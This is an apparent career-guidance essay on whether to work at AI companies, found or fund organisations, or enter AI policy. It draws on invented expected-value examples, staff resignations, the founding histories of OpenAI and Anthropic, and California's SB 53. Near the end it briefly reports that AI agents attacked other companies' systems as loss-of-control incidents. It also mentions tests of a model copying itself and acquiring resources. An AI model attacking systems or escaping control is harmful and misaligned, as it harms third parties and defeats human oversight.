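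Holden Karnofsky, speaking only for himself, told Robert Wiblin that if he ran an AI company, he would stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less clear cases, he would ask what a pause could achieve. It might persuade governments and rivals to act, or they might laugh at it and carry on. On a more favourable reading, then, a company that gives up an automatic pause could be trying to keep its influence for a moment when stopping would do more good. But a company that never intends to stop could give the same explanation.

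*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes a longer shift in a company's aims. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team, and left in 2026, no longer confident that the world was better off because the company existed. According to the letter, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on making models more capable at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward, and eventually came to favour progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Zarkesh attributes this shift to people trusting their own company more than its rivals, which lets them justify almost any compromise that keeps it ahead.

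The letter also gives Anthropic credit for recent sacrifices, including a delay to pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had pushed pre-training back by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted better security and alignment first. He called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

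The delay supports the favourable reading of the dropped pledge, because Anthropic slowed down when no rule required it to. It also fits a less favourable reading, in which the company accepts a short delay because it loses little by waiting and improves its reputation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the candidate initially thinks Anthropic is equally likely to make large sacrifices for safety or only small ones. If such a delay has a 60 percent chance in the first case and a 40 percent chance in the second, it raises her probability of the first only from 50 to 60 percent.

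A second delay could give her much stronger evidence. Suppose the security work is unfinished in January and a rival has just released a stronger model. The company might then have a 30 percent chance of postponing again if it is willing to make large sacrifices, but only a 5 percent chance if it will make only small ones. Seeing a second delay would raise her probability that the company is willing to make large sacrifices from 60 to 90 percent.

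The same problem arises in judging rivals. Companies usually keep their models' perplexity losses, which measure how well the models predict text, secret, but OpenAI recently published its own. Zarkesh sees this as a sincere step towards an agreement to slow down, but admits that OpenAI may expect to gain an advantage from limits based on this measure. OpenAI would give stronger evidence of good faith if it kept publishing the figures when they were embarrassing, or accepted a limit that slowed it more than its competitors.

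### How much one hire speeds things up

The estimate of how much the candidate would speed up AI progress depends on the work she would do. 80,000 Hours thinks that training larger models on more data probably speeds up the arrival of powerful AI the most, and that adapting finished models for particular uses does so less. Its rule of thumb is to avoid work that mainly speeds up progress, though it allows exceptions. Faster progress now could also reduce some risks. If researchers slow down while computing power keeps growing, later progress could be more sudden, leaving less time to study systems that are nearly dangerous.

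Anthropic's delay hints at how a single hire might speed a company up. The company is moving more than 100 technical employees to safety projects, many of them from teams that made its models more capable, so some people can do both kinds of work. Hiring a safety specialist might therefore free another engineer to return to building models. The specialist would then cause much of the speed-up from that engineer's work, even if she never improved a model herself. A candidate for a safety job should ask whether hiring her would make the team larger or lead the company to move somebody else out of it.

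### If somebody else would take the job

The candidate in the invented example should compare herself with whoever the company would hire if she turned the job down. So far we have assumed that the job would stay empty. Suppose instead that the next candidate would speed the company up just as much, but would have only a 0.06 chance of changing its practice, compared with her 0.1. The table gives the effect of her choice, in millionths of risk removed, allowing for her 0.5 chance of being hired. As before, the speed-up is three times as dangerous on view B as on view A.

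| If she turns the job down | View A | View B |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody fills it | 3 | −1 |
| The less persuasive candidate fills it | 2 | 2 |
| Somebody just as good fills it | 0 | 0 |

On view B, taking the job is no longer harmful on balance if there is more than a one in three chance that the less persuasive candidate would otherwise fill it. This replaceability argument for taking a safety job works here only because the replacement would do the same damage and less good.

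The replaceability argument works much less well for a job with no safety benefit. If an engineer would add 12 in a million to the risk and the next candidate would add 10, taking the job still adds 2 in a million. 80,000 Hours points out that getting the offer is a reason to think that the person would do the work better than the runner-up, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the companies are short of talented people, so an extra recruit probably increases the total amount of work done. The runner-up may then join a rival. 80,000 Hours gives replaceability little weight for these reasons and because it is hard to model.

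### Taking part in harm

Even someone who is perfectly replaceable might have a reason to refuse a job. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons and badly needs work. An older colleague can get him a job developing them, and if George says no, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it and make faster progress. If only consequences matter, George should accept. Williams thought this ignored the special responsibility people have for what they do themselves.

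80,000 Hours similarly says there is a strong common-sense case against people doing work they believe is harmful, even if someone else would do it anyway. It is wary of doing harm now in order to do more good later, but doesn't rule this out completely. The excuse that someone else would do the work is also odd when a whole workforce relies on it, because a thousand engineers could each truthfully say they would be replaced, yet the models wouldn't exist without engineers.

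This objection is strongest against people who build the dangerous systems. A doctor in a cruel prison works for a harmful institution, but treating prisoners is not itself harmful, and most people wouldn't blame the doctor for it. They might feel differently if the treatment kept prisoners fit for further abuse, or if the doctor's presence reassured inspectors. A safety researcher who finds a dangerous flaw is like the doctor treating a patient, but may also help the company continue by improving its reputation.

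Carlsmith thinks someone who joins a harmful institution should expect, as a first approximation, to strengthen whatever it does. He also thinks the good done in a particular job can outweigh this, and that some of the people working on safety at companies worse than Anthropic are right to be there. He relies on intuition for the moral part of that judgement and doesn't claim to have settled it. People who think nobody may help impose a risk of death on others without their consent will reject his view, however the candidate is estimated to affect the risk.

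### Money and colleagues

AI companies often pay employees partly in shares that they receive only if they stay, and 80,000 Hours says this leads some people to stay longer than they think they should. According to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion and ended its first day of trading at $1.3 trillion. An employee with shares worth $3 million at the offering price would have lost $400,000 that day. Employees who argue for holding back an important model may be arguing for a decision that would cost them a similar amount.

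Carlsmith decided to accept shares, though he recognised that they could bias him. He wanted money to donate, as well as security and freedom for himself and his family. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave, and left open giving up the shares later. Critics of such arrangements think that people who judge whether a model is safe, above all, shouldn't lose money by saying that it isn't. One reply is that a warning may persuade colleagues more if the person giving it stands to lose as much as they do. That is plausible inside a company, but the public can't easily tell whether owning shares has swayed someone's judgement.

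Employees who gave up their shares would still be influenced by their colleagues. Zarkesh recalls that thinking better of Anthropic's rivals made working at Anthropic less comfortable, because distrust of those rivals was a large part of the reason for staying ahead of them. Only after leaving did Zarkesh realise how much this had affected their own reasoning. This is one person's account, and people who have left a company also have a motive to believe they were right to go. Still, it suggests that employees can't tell much about whether they are biased from whether they feel biased.

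The candidate can make it easier to detect changes in her views. Carlsmith had published his main views on AI risk before he joined Anthropic, so other people can see whether they shift towards his employer's. He also agreed with the company that he needs its approval only for public writing about his work there, and said that being unable to write what he wanted would be a strong reason to leave. 80,000 Hours recommends keeping friends outside the company and enough savings to quit. The candidate will also find it easier to follow any conditions for leaving that she sets in advance if she doesn't depend on the job for income.

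### What a resignation shows

Before May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it or reveal that the agreements existed. It ended the practice after a public outcry. Until then, silence from former staff was no evidence that they were satisfied, so a candidate should find out what an employer asks people to sign before relying on how few former staff complain.

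Many have complained since then, but for different reasons. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* describes two departures in one week of February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. Her objection may be a good one, but it is weak evidence about whether a safety role there reduces the risk of extinction.

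Jacob Coxon's resignation in September drew much more attention. He had spent three years on pre-training research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. In a post reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He is well placed to say how fast the companies are moving, but he worked on making models more capable, so his experience is weaker evidence than Robinson's about what safety teams can achieve.

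Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, warns that public resignations often serve to excuse the person leaving or to advertise their next venture. That suspicion is weaker when leaving means giving up money. Coxon left Anthropic before all his shares had vested. But he kept an OpenAI stake that he called "blood money", and promised to donate its full value to AI safety organisations only after people had mocked him for keeping it.

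Someone equally worried about AI can also move in the other direction. VKTR reports that Dylan Scandinaro left a safety job at Anthropic in February 2026 to become head of preparedness at OpenAI, while warning of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm". His move and Coxon's both show that people inside the companies take the danger seriously, but not whether it is better to work on it there or somewhere else.

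People who stay are no more representative than people who leave, since companies tend to hire and keep those who believe in them. The candidate could ask both groups the same factual questions, such as whether managers had ever upheld a safety objection that cost money, or whether a team had received the computing power it was promised. If both groups gave the same answers, she could trust those answers more than anyone's overall opinion of the company.

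### Whether outsiders can do more

Coxon now says only political action will slow the companies down, and Robinson now thinks stronger incentives for safety have to come from outside the companies, because their culture won't produce them. People who want governments to restrain AI development add that companies have strong reasons to resist, so their employees are badly placed to help. Carlsmith agrees that restraint is extremely important, but argues that employees can help by sharing evidence of danger and supporting regulation. He also thinks a pause would achieve much less if nobody used the time to learn how to make AI safe.

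The main practical advantage of working at an AI company is access to the most capable models. 80,000 Hours mentions alternatives with fewer drawbacks, including government institutes, universities and non-profit research groups such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. A researcher at one of these might have weaker models to study and less computing power, but could criticise any AI company without asking permission or losing money.

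That advantage may be shrinking. Zarkesh says that Anthropic has begun to embed external evaluators, and Amodei has called for laws that would give such evaluators the same access as employees and let regulators block unsafe training or releases. If outsiders got that access, the candidate could test the same models without owning shares in the company. She would still have less say over how the company builds its next model, so the inside job would be better only if she had good evidence that safety staff affect those decisions.

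## Deciding whether to found or fund an organisation

Founding an organisation can do far more good or harm than taking a job, and the founder may be unable to undo it. A founder who decides that the organisation does harm can resign, but it keeps its staff, money and reputation, and other people decide how to use them, whereas most of an employee's effect on a company ends soon after she leaves. A funder usually has even less control than a founder, because nobody can take back money that the organisation has already spent.

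In the invented example, the value of founding the organisation depends heavily on whether the founder can close it. The candidate's training organisation had an expected value of 1.5 at even odds, from a gain of 6 on view A and a loss of 3 on view B. If she could find out that view B was true and close the organisation before it did any harm, she would avoid that loss, and the expected value would double to 3. But by then her board, staff or donors might want to continue. If she has only a 40 percent chance of being able to close it, the expected value is 2.1.

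Before she starts, she should write down her answers to three questions:

- **Would someone else have founded it?** If another team would have started something similar a year later, her effect is a year's head start, plus any difference in how well the two teams would have run it.
- **Does it draw people and money from better uses?** She can ask her first recruits and donors what they would do otherwise.
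- **What happens if its aims change?** She needs to know who could change them, and whether anyone could stop that person when stopping them would cost staff and investors a lot of money.

### OpenAI's founding

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces a May 2015 email in which Sam Altman told Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. This argument has the same weakness as the replaceability argument for taking a harmful job. If Google speeds up to stay ahead of a new rival, founding that rival changes when AI arrives as well as who builds it.

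The public announcement that December gave other reasons. OpenAI (2015) described itself as a non-profit research company, free from financial obligations. It would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Its funders had committed $1 billion. The company's website now says it aims to spread AI as broadly and evenly "as possible", but *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) copied the press release at the time, and that version reads "as is possible safely". Anyone who judges founders by their original reasons should therefore look for a copy from the time.

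The plan to do without investors failed first. According to OpenAI (2024), its leaders realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars for computing power. They and Musk agreed to create a for-profit company, but he wanted a majority of the shares and full control. They refused, and he left in February 2018. This is OpenAI's own account, published with selected emails while Musk was suing it. In 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company under the non-profit, explaining that no existing legal structure let it raise enough money while serving its mission. Investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, according to Down To Earth's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*. In 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3 only to paying customers and kept the model's inner workings secret.

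The founders had also planned a safeguard. Altman told Musk in November 2015 that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. The board's power was tested in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman for not being consistently candid. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. WSOC-TV's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* reports that two former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were among the witnesses who later described concerns about his truthfulness at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not rule on whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission.

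OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in 2025, so its directors must weigh a social mission against shareholders' interests. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still has formal control. In a critical commentary, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Bracy (2026) reports that a special share would let the foundation control the board even if it sold its 26 percent stake. But the non-profit board also had formal control in 2023, and it still gave in to people who could threaten to take their work or money elsewhere.

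Most of OpenAI's claims about its structure have therefore turned out to be wrong. Altman's original claim is much harder to test, because nobody can observe a world in which Google had no such rival. The evidence is mixed. OpenAI prevented Google from developing advanced AI alone, but it also led to more competitors. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and seven former OpenAI leaders founded Anthropic. Google announced its own chatbot within about ten weeks of OpenAI launching ChatGPT in November 2022. A defender of OpenAI could reply that other people would soon have started similar companies, since the technology was advancing quickly.

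### The $30 million grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended giving OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) says the foundation expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money. The foundation considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two organisations best placed to make AI safety a respectable field in industry. If transformative AI arrived within 20 years, it thought OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. The foundation also found planning more than ten years ahead very hard, so it wanted to be close enough to OpenAI to respond to whatever happened.

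Open Philanthropy correctly forecast OpenAI's importance, and a foundation that had funded only small research groups would have missed OpenAI. The grant may also have mattered more than its size suggests. Its $30 million was only 3 percent of the $1 billion that OpenAI's funders had committed, but in July 2017 OpenAI's research director, Ilya Sutskever, was proposing to spend at most $12 million on a large expansion of its hardware. Open Philanthropy did not publicly discuss whether its money or endorsement might speed up dangerous technology, though it may have considered this privately, since it said that it could not convey all its thinking about the size of the grant.

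Hoffman raised a different worry at the time in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, arguing that OpenAI diverted attention and money from groups working directly on alignment and would make it harder for them to raise funds later. Total funding for AI safety has since grown, which counts against the strongest version of this objection. But nobody knows how much those groups would have received if Open Philanthropy had offered them the $30 million instead.

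Open Philanthropy was also close to the people it was funding. It relied heavily on its technical advisers to identify the leading organisations, and two of them, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI. Both shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this, so readers could discount its judgement, but the advice still wasn't independent.

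Open Philanthropy did plan to ask good questions later. After three years, it would ask whether OpenAI was a significant force for reducing risk, or whether the partnership was helping it become one. It also planned to look each year for concrete differences in what OpenAI did. Someone with access to the board's records could check whether Karnofsky's objections had changed any decisions. However, Open Philanthropy didn't name a result that would count as failure, and OpenAI created its capped-profit company before the three years had passed. A stronger plan would have stated in advance what the foundation would do if OpenAI took on investors.

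### Anthropic's founding

Anthropic's founders expected other companies to build powerful AI whatever Anthropic did. They argued that a company focused on safety could study the most capable models, pay for that research by selling them, and set standards for its rivals. By its own account, Anthropic had trained a version of its Claude model by spring 2022 and kept it for safety research. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. The delay showed some restraint but didn't prevent a race to release chatbots.

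The claim that such a company could raise enough money to compete has proved correct. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026 and another $26 billion in a private sale, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

Evidence partly supports the claim about setting standards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published policies like Anthropic's responsible scaling policy within about a year. But governments were also pressing for such policies, and in May 2024 sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish them. Anthropic's policy may only have shown rivals what to write or made them act sooner. Its influence is also less valuable if the rules don't last, and Anthropic has since dropped its own pledge to pause.

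There is also evidence that Anthropic made competition more intense. It added another company at the frontier, backed by more than $100 billion of new money, and a former team leader's letter, discussed in the previous section, describes its growing determination to stay ahead. Researchers could measure the effect by checking whether rivals brought forward their release dates when Anthropic was about to release a model. The results would be hard to interpret, because OpenAI and Google would have been competing with each other even without Anthropic.

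Anthropic's founders tried to avoid losing control the way OpenAI's board had. A Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint four of the seven directors, and the founders effectively choose the other three. Dissolving the trust requires the agreement of all seven founders and a majority of shareholders' votes. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the founders keep 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. If those votes count the same way here, the founders could dissolve the trust without anyone else's support, although any one of them could block this. The arrangement therefore protects Anthropic's mission from outside investors much better than from the founders acting together.

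Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, told NPR that if the trust wanted to delay a model for extra tests, Anthropic's founders might join with employees, who hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, to oppose it. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but experts quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* think this leaves it wide freedom to decide how to measure the public benefit. One of them, Sarah Kreps, expects the real test to come when pursuing that benefit becomes costly. The trust has not yet publicly overruled the founders on such a decision.

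Whether Anthropic has made the world safer depends on what its founders would have done otherwise. If they had stayed at OpenAI, they might have helped its board win the 2023 dispute over Sam Altman's leadership, or they might have lost alongside the board and made OpenAI's models more capable. People can study what happened to other safety-minded staff who stayed, but they can't observe what would have happened at OpenAI if Anthropic's seven founders had stayed too.

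### An organisation with nearer goals

The founding of METR, which tests AI models and began in 2022 as a team inside another non-profit, is easier to judge. Its near-term aim is for companies and governments to use its tests when they decide how to handle a new model. OpenAI's 2023 safety report on GPT-4 describes how the team tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. Anthropic credited the team with the framework that inspired its responsible scaling policy, so both organisations can claim credit for the policies that followed.

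Anyone can search companies' safety reports and government publications for mentions of METR's tests. Finding out whether a bad result ever changed a decision is harder, but people at the companies know, and some might say. The founders could have written down a prediction that others could score, for example that two companies would give them access to unreleased models within two years.

Similar organisations also show what might have happened without METR. Apollo Research, another evaluator, started in 2023, so companies would probably have had some outside testing anyway, though perhaps later and of a different kind. Founding METR was also easier to reverse than founding OpenAI. If METR's tests became misleading, companies and governments could stop using them, while a publicly released model may be impossible to recall. But METR's long-run effects are no easier to check than OpenAI's.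 Good tests might prevent a catastrophe, or they might reassure people about a model that is dangerous in ways nobody tested.

### Hits-based giving

Karnofsky's approach to philanthropy helps explain the OpenAI grant. In 2016 he set out the case for *hits-based giving*, in which a few enormous successes have to make up for many failures. He compared a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 deaths with one that had a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000. The expected values are equal, so he would consider either grant. He was willing to fund work that was more than 90 percent likely to fail.

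Karnofsky's examples include the Rockefeller Foundation's support for agricultural research, which many people credit with starting the Green Revolution and saving over a billion lives. He argued that a funder who demands strong evidence will usually back an idea only after others have explored and funded it. These cases show that a few grants can have huge effects, but we can't tell from a list of remembered successes how often such bets succeed. Karnofsky also noted that he had picked his examples for the size of their effects, not for whether the effects were good.

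Critics can object that this doctrine excuses any single failure. If a funder expects nine grants in ten to fail, a failed grant fits that expectation, while one success seems to prove that the approach works. The funder's record over many grants is a fairer test, and *How many hits does hits-based giving get* proposed counting the hits across a portfolio.

Suppose a funder expects one grant in ten to be a hit. Even if that is right, there is a 12 percent chance of no hits in 20 grants, so the funder could reasonably ask for patience. After 50 grants, the chance of no hits is only 0.5 percent, and the chance of one or none is 3 percent, so either result would be strong evidence that the funder was wrong about the hit rate. Five hits would also count against the approach if each had prevented only 1,000 deaths, because they would prevent 5,000 deaths in total, while 50 safe grants in Karnofsky's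 example would prevent 25,000. The funder has to define a hit before making the grants and leave out successes that would have happened anyway.

An assessment of hits-based giving also has to count harm. Five grants that each save 5,000 lives do no net good if another causes 25,000 deaths. Hits-based giving is a good answer to the complaint that a grant wasted money, but critics of the OpenAI grant usually complain that it helped speed up a dangerous technology. Karnofsky did recommend considering the worst plausible result of each grant, and he ruled out deception and coercion for the sake of a good cause.

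When grants are meant to improve the far future, a funder can count only near-term successes, such as a government adopting a policy. A portfolio with many such successes could still do harm if all its grants depend on the same mistaken view about what reduces risk.

### The unilateralist's curse

Karnofsky advised funders to be careful with projects that others have turned down, because they may have had good reasons. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show why this caution matters even when everyone means well. If several groups can each start a project on their own, whether it goes ahead depends on the most optimistic group. The more groups there are, the more likely at least one of them is to badly overestimate the project. Bostrom and colleagues call this the *unilateralist's curse*.

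If each of *N* groups independently has a probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful project to be good, the chance that at least one starts it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If ten groups could each start a harmful project, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding to do so, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. In 1859 many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, and it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who brought them because he thought a few could do little harm. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

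The groups can protect themselves by requiring some agreement before anyone acts, but they will then miss some good projects. The table compares the harmful project with an unusual but good one that each group has only a 20 percent chance of recognising.

| Who must approve the project | Harmful project starts | Good project starts |
|---|---|---|
| Any one group | 65 percent | 89 percent |
| At least two groups | 26 percent | 62 percent |
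| A majority of the ten | Less than 0.1 percent | 0.6 percent |

Requiring a second group to agree removes more than half the danger and keeps most of the benefit. A majority vote removes nearly all the danger, but also nearly all the benefit. Bostrom and colleagues recommend sharing information first, then deferring to a vote or an existing institution if people still disagree. American biologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until they could agree on safety rules.

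A founder who can't consult the others in her position can set herself a higher standard by asking what she would believe about the project if she knew they had all decided against it. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' models, the true value of projects averages zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors in each group's estimate have the same standard deviation. If only one group can act, it should go ahead whenever its estimate is above zero. With two groups, each should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that groups which allow for the problem in this way largely avoid it.

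*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that society has often gained from people who acted against the majority, and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access would probably have voted against it. They reply that people may be more likely to remember mavericks who were right than those who were wrong. The objection is stronger for reversible projects, since a bad experiment that someone can stop does much less harm than a missed discovery. It is much weaker for founding a frontier AI company, which the founders may be unable to close or control.

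The 65 percent figure also assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently. Founders who read the same essays, know the same people and apply to the same funders tend to make the same mistakes. If all ten groups always made the same mistakes, the chance that anyone starts the harmful project would fall to 10 percent, but whenever one group approved it, all ten would, so a vote would give no protection. The founder should therefore look for people outside her circle who considered starting something similar and decided not to, and ask them why.

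## Deciding whether to move into policy

A founder controls her own organisation, at least at first, while someone who works in government controls very little but can help make rules that apply to every company, including careless ones that would ignore outside advice. In the invented example, the case for the candidate's policy job depends on four claims: she gets a post close to decisions about AI, she influences one of those decisions, the government enacts and enforces the resulting rule, and the rule reduces the risk of catastrophe.

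Suppose her chance of reaching such a post is 0.5. If she does, she has a 0.02 chance of being decisive at some point, which means that a serious proposal goes forward that would otherwise have gone nowhere. The chance that lawmakers then pass it and officials enforce it is 0.25, and on view A the rule cuts the risk by 4 in 10,000. The expected benefit is

0.5 × 0.02 × 0.25 × 0.0004 = 0.000001, or 1 in a million.

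On view B, more of the danger comes from the speed of AI progress. A rule that makes companies test their models without slowing them down would then cut the danger by less, say 2 in 10,000, and the policy job is worth 0.5 in a million. Earlier sections used these values for the job.

She has only a 1 in 400 chance of bringing about an enforced rule that wouldn't otherwise exist. The job still saves 8,000 lives in expectation on view A and 4,000 on view B, because the rule would protect everyone alive.

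She can estimate the first factor from base rates for similar posts, and the third by counting how many comparable bills became law and how often officials enforced them. Her chance of being decisive is much harder to estimate. The cut in risk, which comes late in the causal chain, is the most uncertain factor. If it were 4 in a million instead of 4 in 10,000, the job would be worth a hundredth as much.

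### Why influence is hard to attribute

Even after a law passes, it is hard to tell who was responsible. In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, Teles and Schmitt (2011) compare two American campaigns, one for health care reform and one for a cap-and-trade law to limit carbon emissions. Both lasted more than a decade, had plenty of money and won over some businesses. Congress passed the health care law in 2010, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been mainly luck. If so, having worked on the winning campaign is weak evidence of skill.

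Many groups contribute to any law, and several usually claim to have been decisive. Results also come slowly. Campaigners spent years on litigation and quiet persuasion before Congress repealed the ban on openly gay soldiers in 2010, and for much of that time they would have seemed to be failing. Past success is a poor guide to the next attempt because opponents adapt. Flooding Congress with phone calls, for example, stopped working once everyone did it. A victory also may not last. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 unravelled over the following years, while airline deregulation survived.

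Teles and Schmitt therefore advise funders to judge advocates rather than particular campaigns, by asking how well an organisation adapts and whether policymakers trust it. The candidate could choose an employer in the same way, by asking legislative staff whose advice they use. However, rivals may judge an organisation too harshly and friends too kindly. Reputation also measures how much influence an organisation has, not whether that influence does any good.

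### Process tracing

*Process tracing* is a way of testing explanations of a single event. An investigator lists the possible explanations, works out what each implies about the steps leading to the event, and looks for evidence that those steps occurred. In *Process Tracing for Program Evaluation*, Bennett suggests asking "Who should have conveyed what information to whom, when, and with what effect". He advises investigators to consider many rival explanations, be equally tough on all of them, and allow for the biases of their sources.

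Suppose the candidate believes that her memo changed a bill. For this to be true, she must have sent it before the change. This is a *hoop test*. Failing it would rule out her claim, but passing it proves little, because many other people sent memos too. A *smoking gun* is evidence that would be very surprising if her claim were false, such as a draft in which a legislator's aide had pasted her wording and asked her to check it.

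Say she starts out 50 percent confident that her memo mattered, and thinks a search would turn up such a draft 30 percent of the time if it did and 1 percent of the time if it didn't. Finding one should raise her confidence to 97 percent, while finding nothing should lower it only to 41 percent. Bennett thinks explicit calculations like this are promising but unproven. Aston and Wadeson (2023), in *Process Tracing Innovations in Practice*, prefer to grade the evidence without formal probabilities. Either way, the candidate should write down what she expects to find before she looks. According to BetterEvaluation, a guide to evaluation methods, evidence strong enough to confirm one explanation and rule out the others is rarely available.

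### Tracing California's AI law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has a useful public record. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. He also convened a group of experts, who recommended an approach they called "trust but verify" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025. Newsom signed SB 53 that September. Suppose someone who worked on the report wants to know whether it shaped the law.

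| If the report shaped the law | If the law would have been much the same anyway |
|---|---|
| New duties enter the bill after the report appears | The duties were already in the bill or in SB 1047 |
| Lawmakers' documents trace particular clauses to the report | Lawmakers cite the report mainly to win support |
| The bill departs from SB 1047 where the report recommends it | The bill departs from SB 1047 only where the governor or companies had objected |
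| Drafters remember changing their plans after reading it | Drafters remember using it to defend plans they already had |

The timing fits the first explanation. In July 2025, the month after the report, Senator Scott Wiener announced that he was expanding SB 53 into a transparency law and said the new provisions drew on the group's recommendations. A California State Assembly committee analysis that month traced one clause, a requirement for annual outside audits from 2030, to the group.

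This evidence is weaker than it looks. Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, already included audits, so he didn't need the report to give him the idea. He also had a good reason to credit experts Newsom had chosen, because he needed Newsom's signature. SB 1047 would have required companies to be able to shut down a model, while the July version required them to disclose whether they could. That change fits the report's emphasis on transparency, but Wiener may also have made it to avoid a second veto.

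Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) confirms that the final law left out the audit requirement, and Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by technology companies weakened the bill. The clause with the clearest link to the report therefore never became law. The record supports the modest claim that the report probably helped a transparency law pass in a form Newsom would sign. Showing that one contributor was decisive would require drafts or the drafters' recollections.

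California returned to outside audits in September 2026 with two new laws that set up a framework for them and a register of auditors (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). The 2025 report may have helped bring about these laws, but by then AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had attacked other companies' systems, and public alarm explains the laws at least as well.

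### Enactment and effect

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and all developers of frontier models must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. Large developers that break these rules face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

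There is much less evidence that the law has changed what companies do. The bill sets no particular standards for the plans, according to a September 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that companies must keep their own commitments but the state has no systematic way to check whether they do. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, so the law evidently doesn't stop a company from weakening its promises.

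The law's reporting rules also have gaps. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) says the law sets a high bar for what companies must report. In September 2026 Newsom asked state agencies how to extend the rules to loss-of-control incidents such as that summer's attacks, which suggests the law did not clearly cover them.

California must begin publishing annual summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports by January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. These summaries will give some idea of whether companies are reporting, but not of whether the reports reduced any risk. Better evidence of reduced risk would be a case where a company added a test or delayed a release because it had to publish its reasoning.

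A law can also matter by leading other places to adopt similar ones. In *Trust but Verify*, a report on how to implement SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say that the law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. One of the report's authors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the California expert group, so they have some reason to credit SB 53 with wide influence. New York's bill was well under way before California's passed, as Winshell's title implies. SB 53 may have affected the final wording in New York, but it didn't inspire the idea of having a law there.

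### Policy fellowships

Many people enter government through a fellowship that pays them to work for a year or two in a legislature, agency or think tank. A fellowship can report how many fellows got posts, how many stayed in policy, and which decisions they influenced. The number of posts is the easiest to measure and the least informative, because the programme arranges the posts itself.

The figures discussed earlier, which BlueDot Impact and MATS collected themselves, cover jobs and publications, not government decisions. A policy fellowship's own figures need the same checks for how many people didn't reply and whether there is a comparison group.

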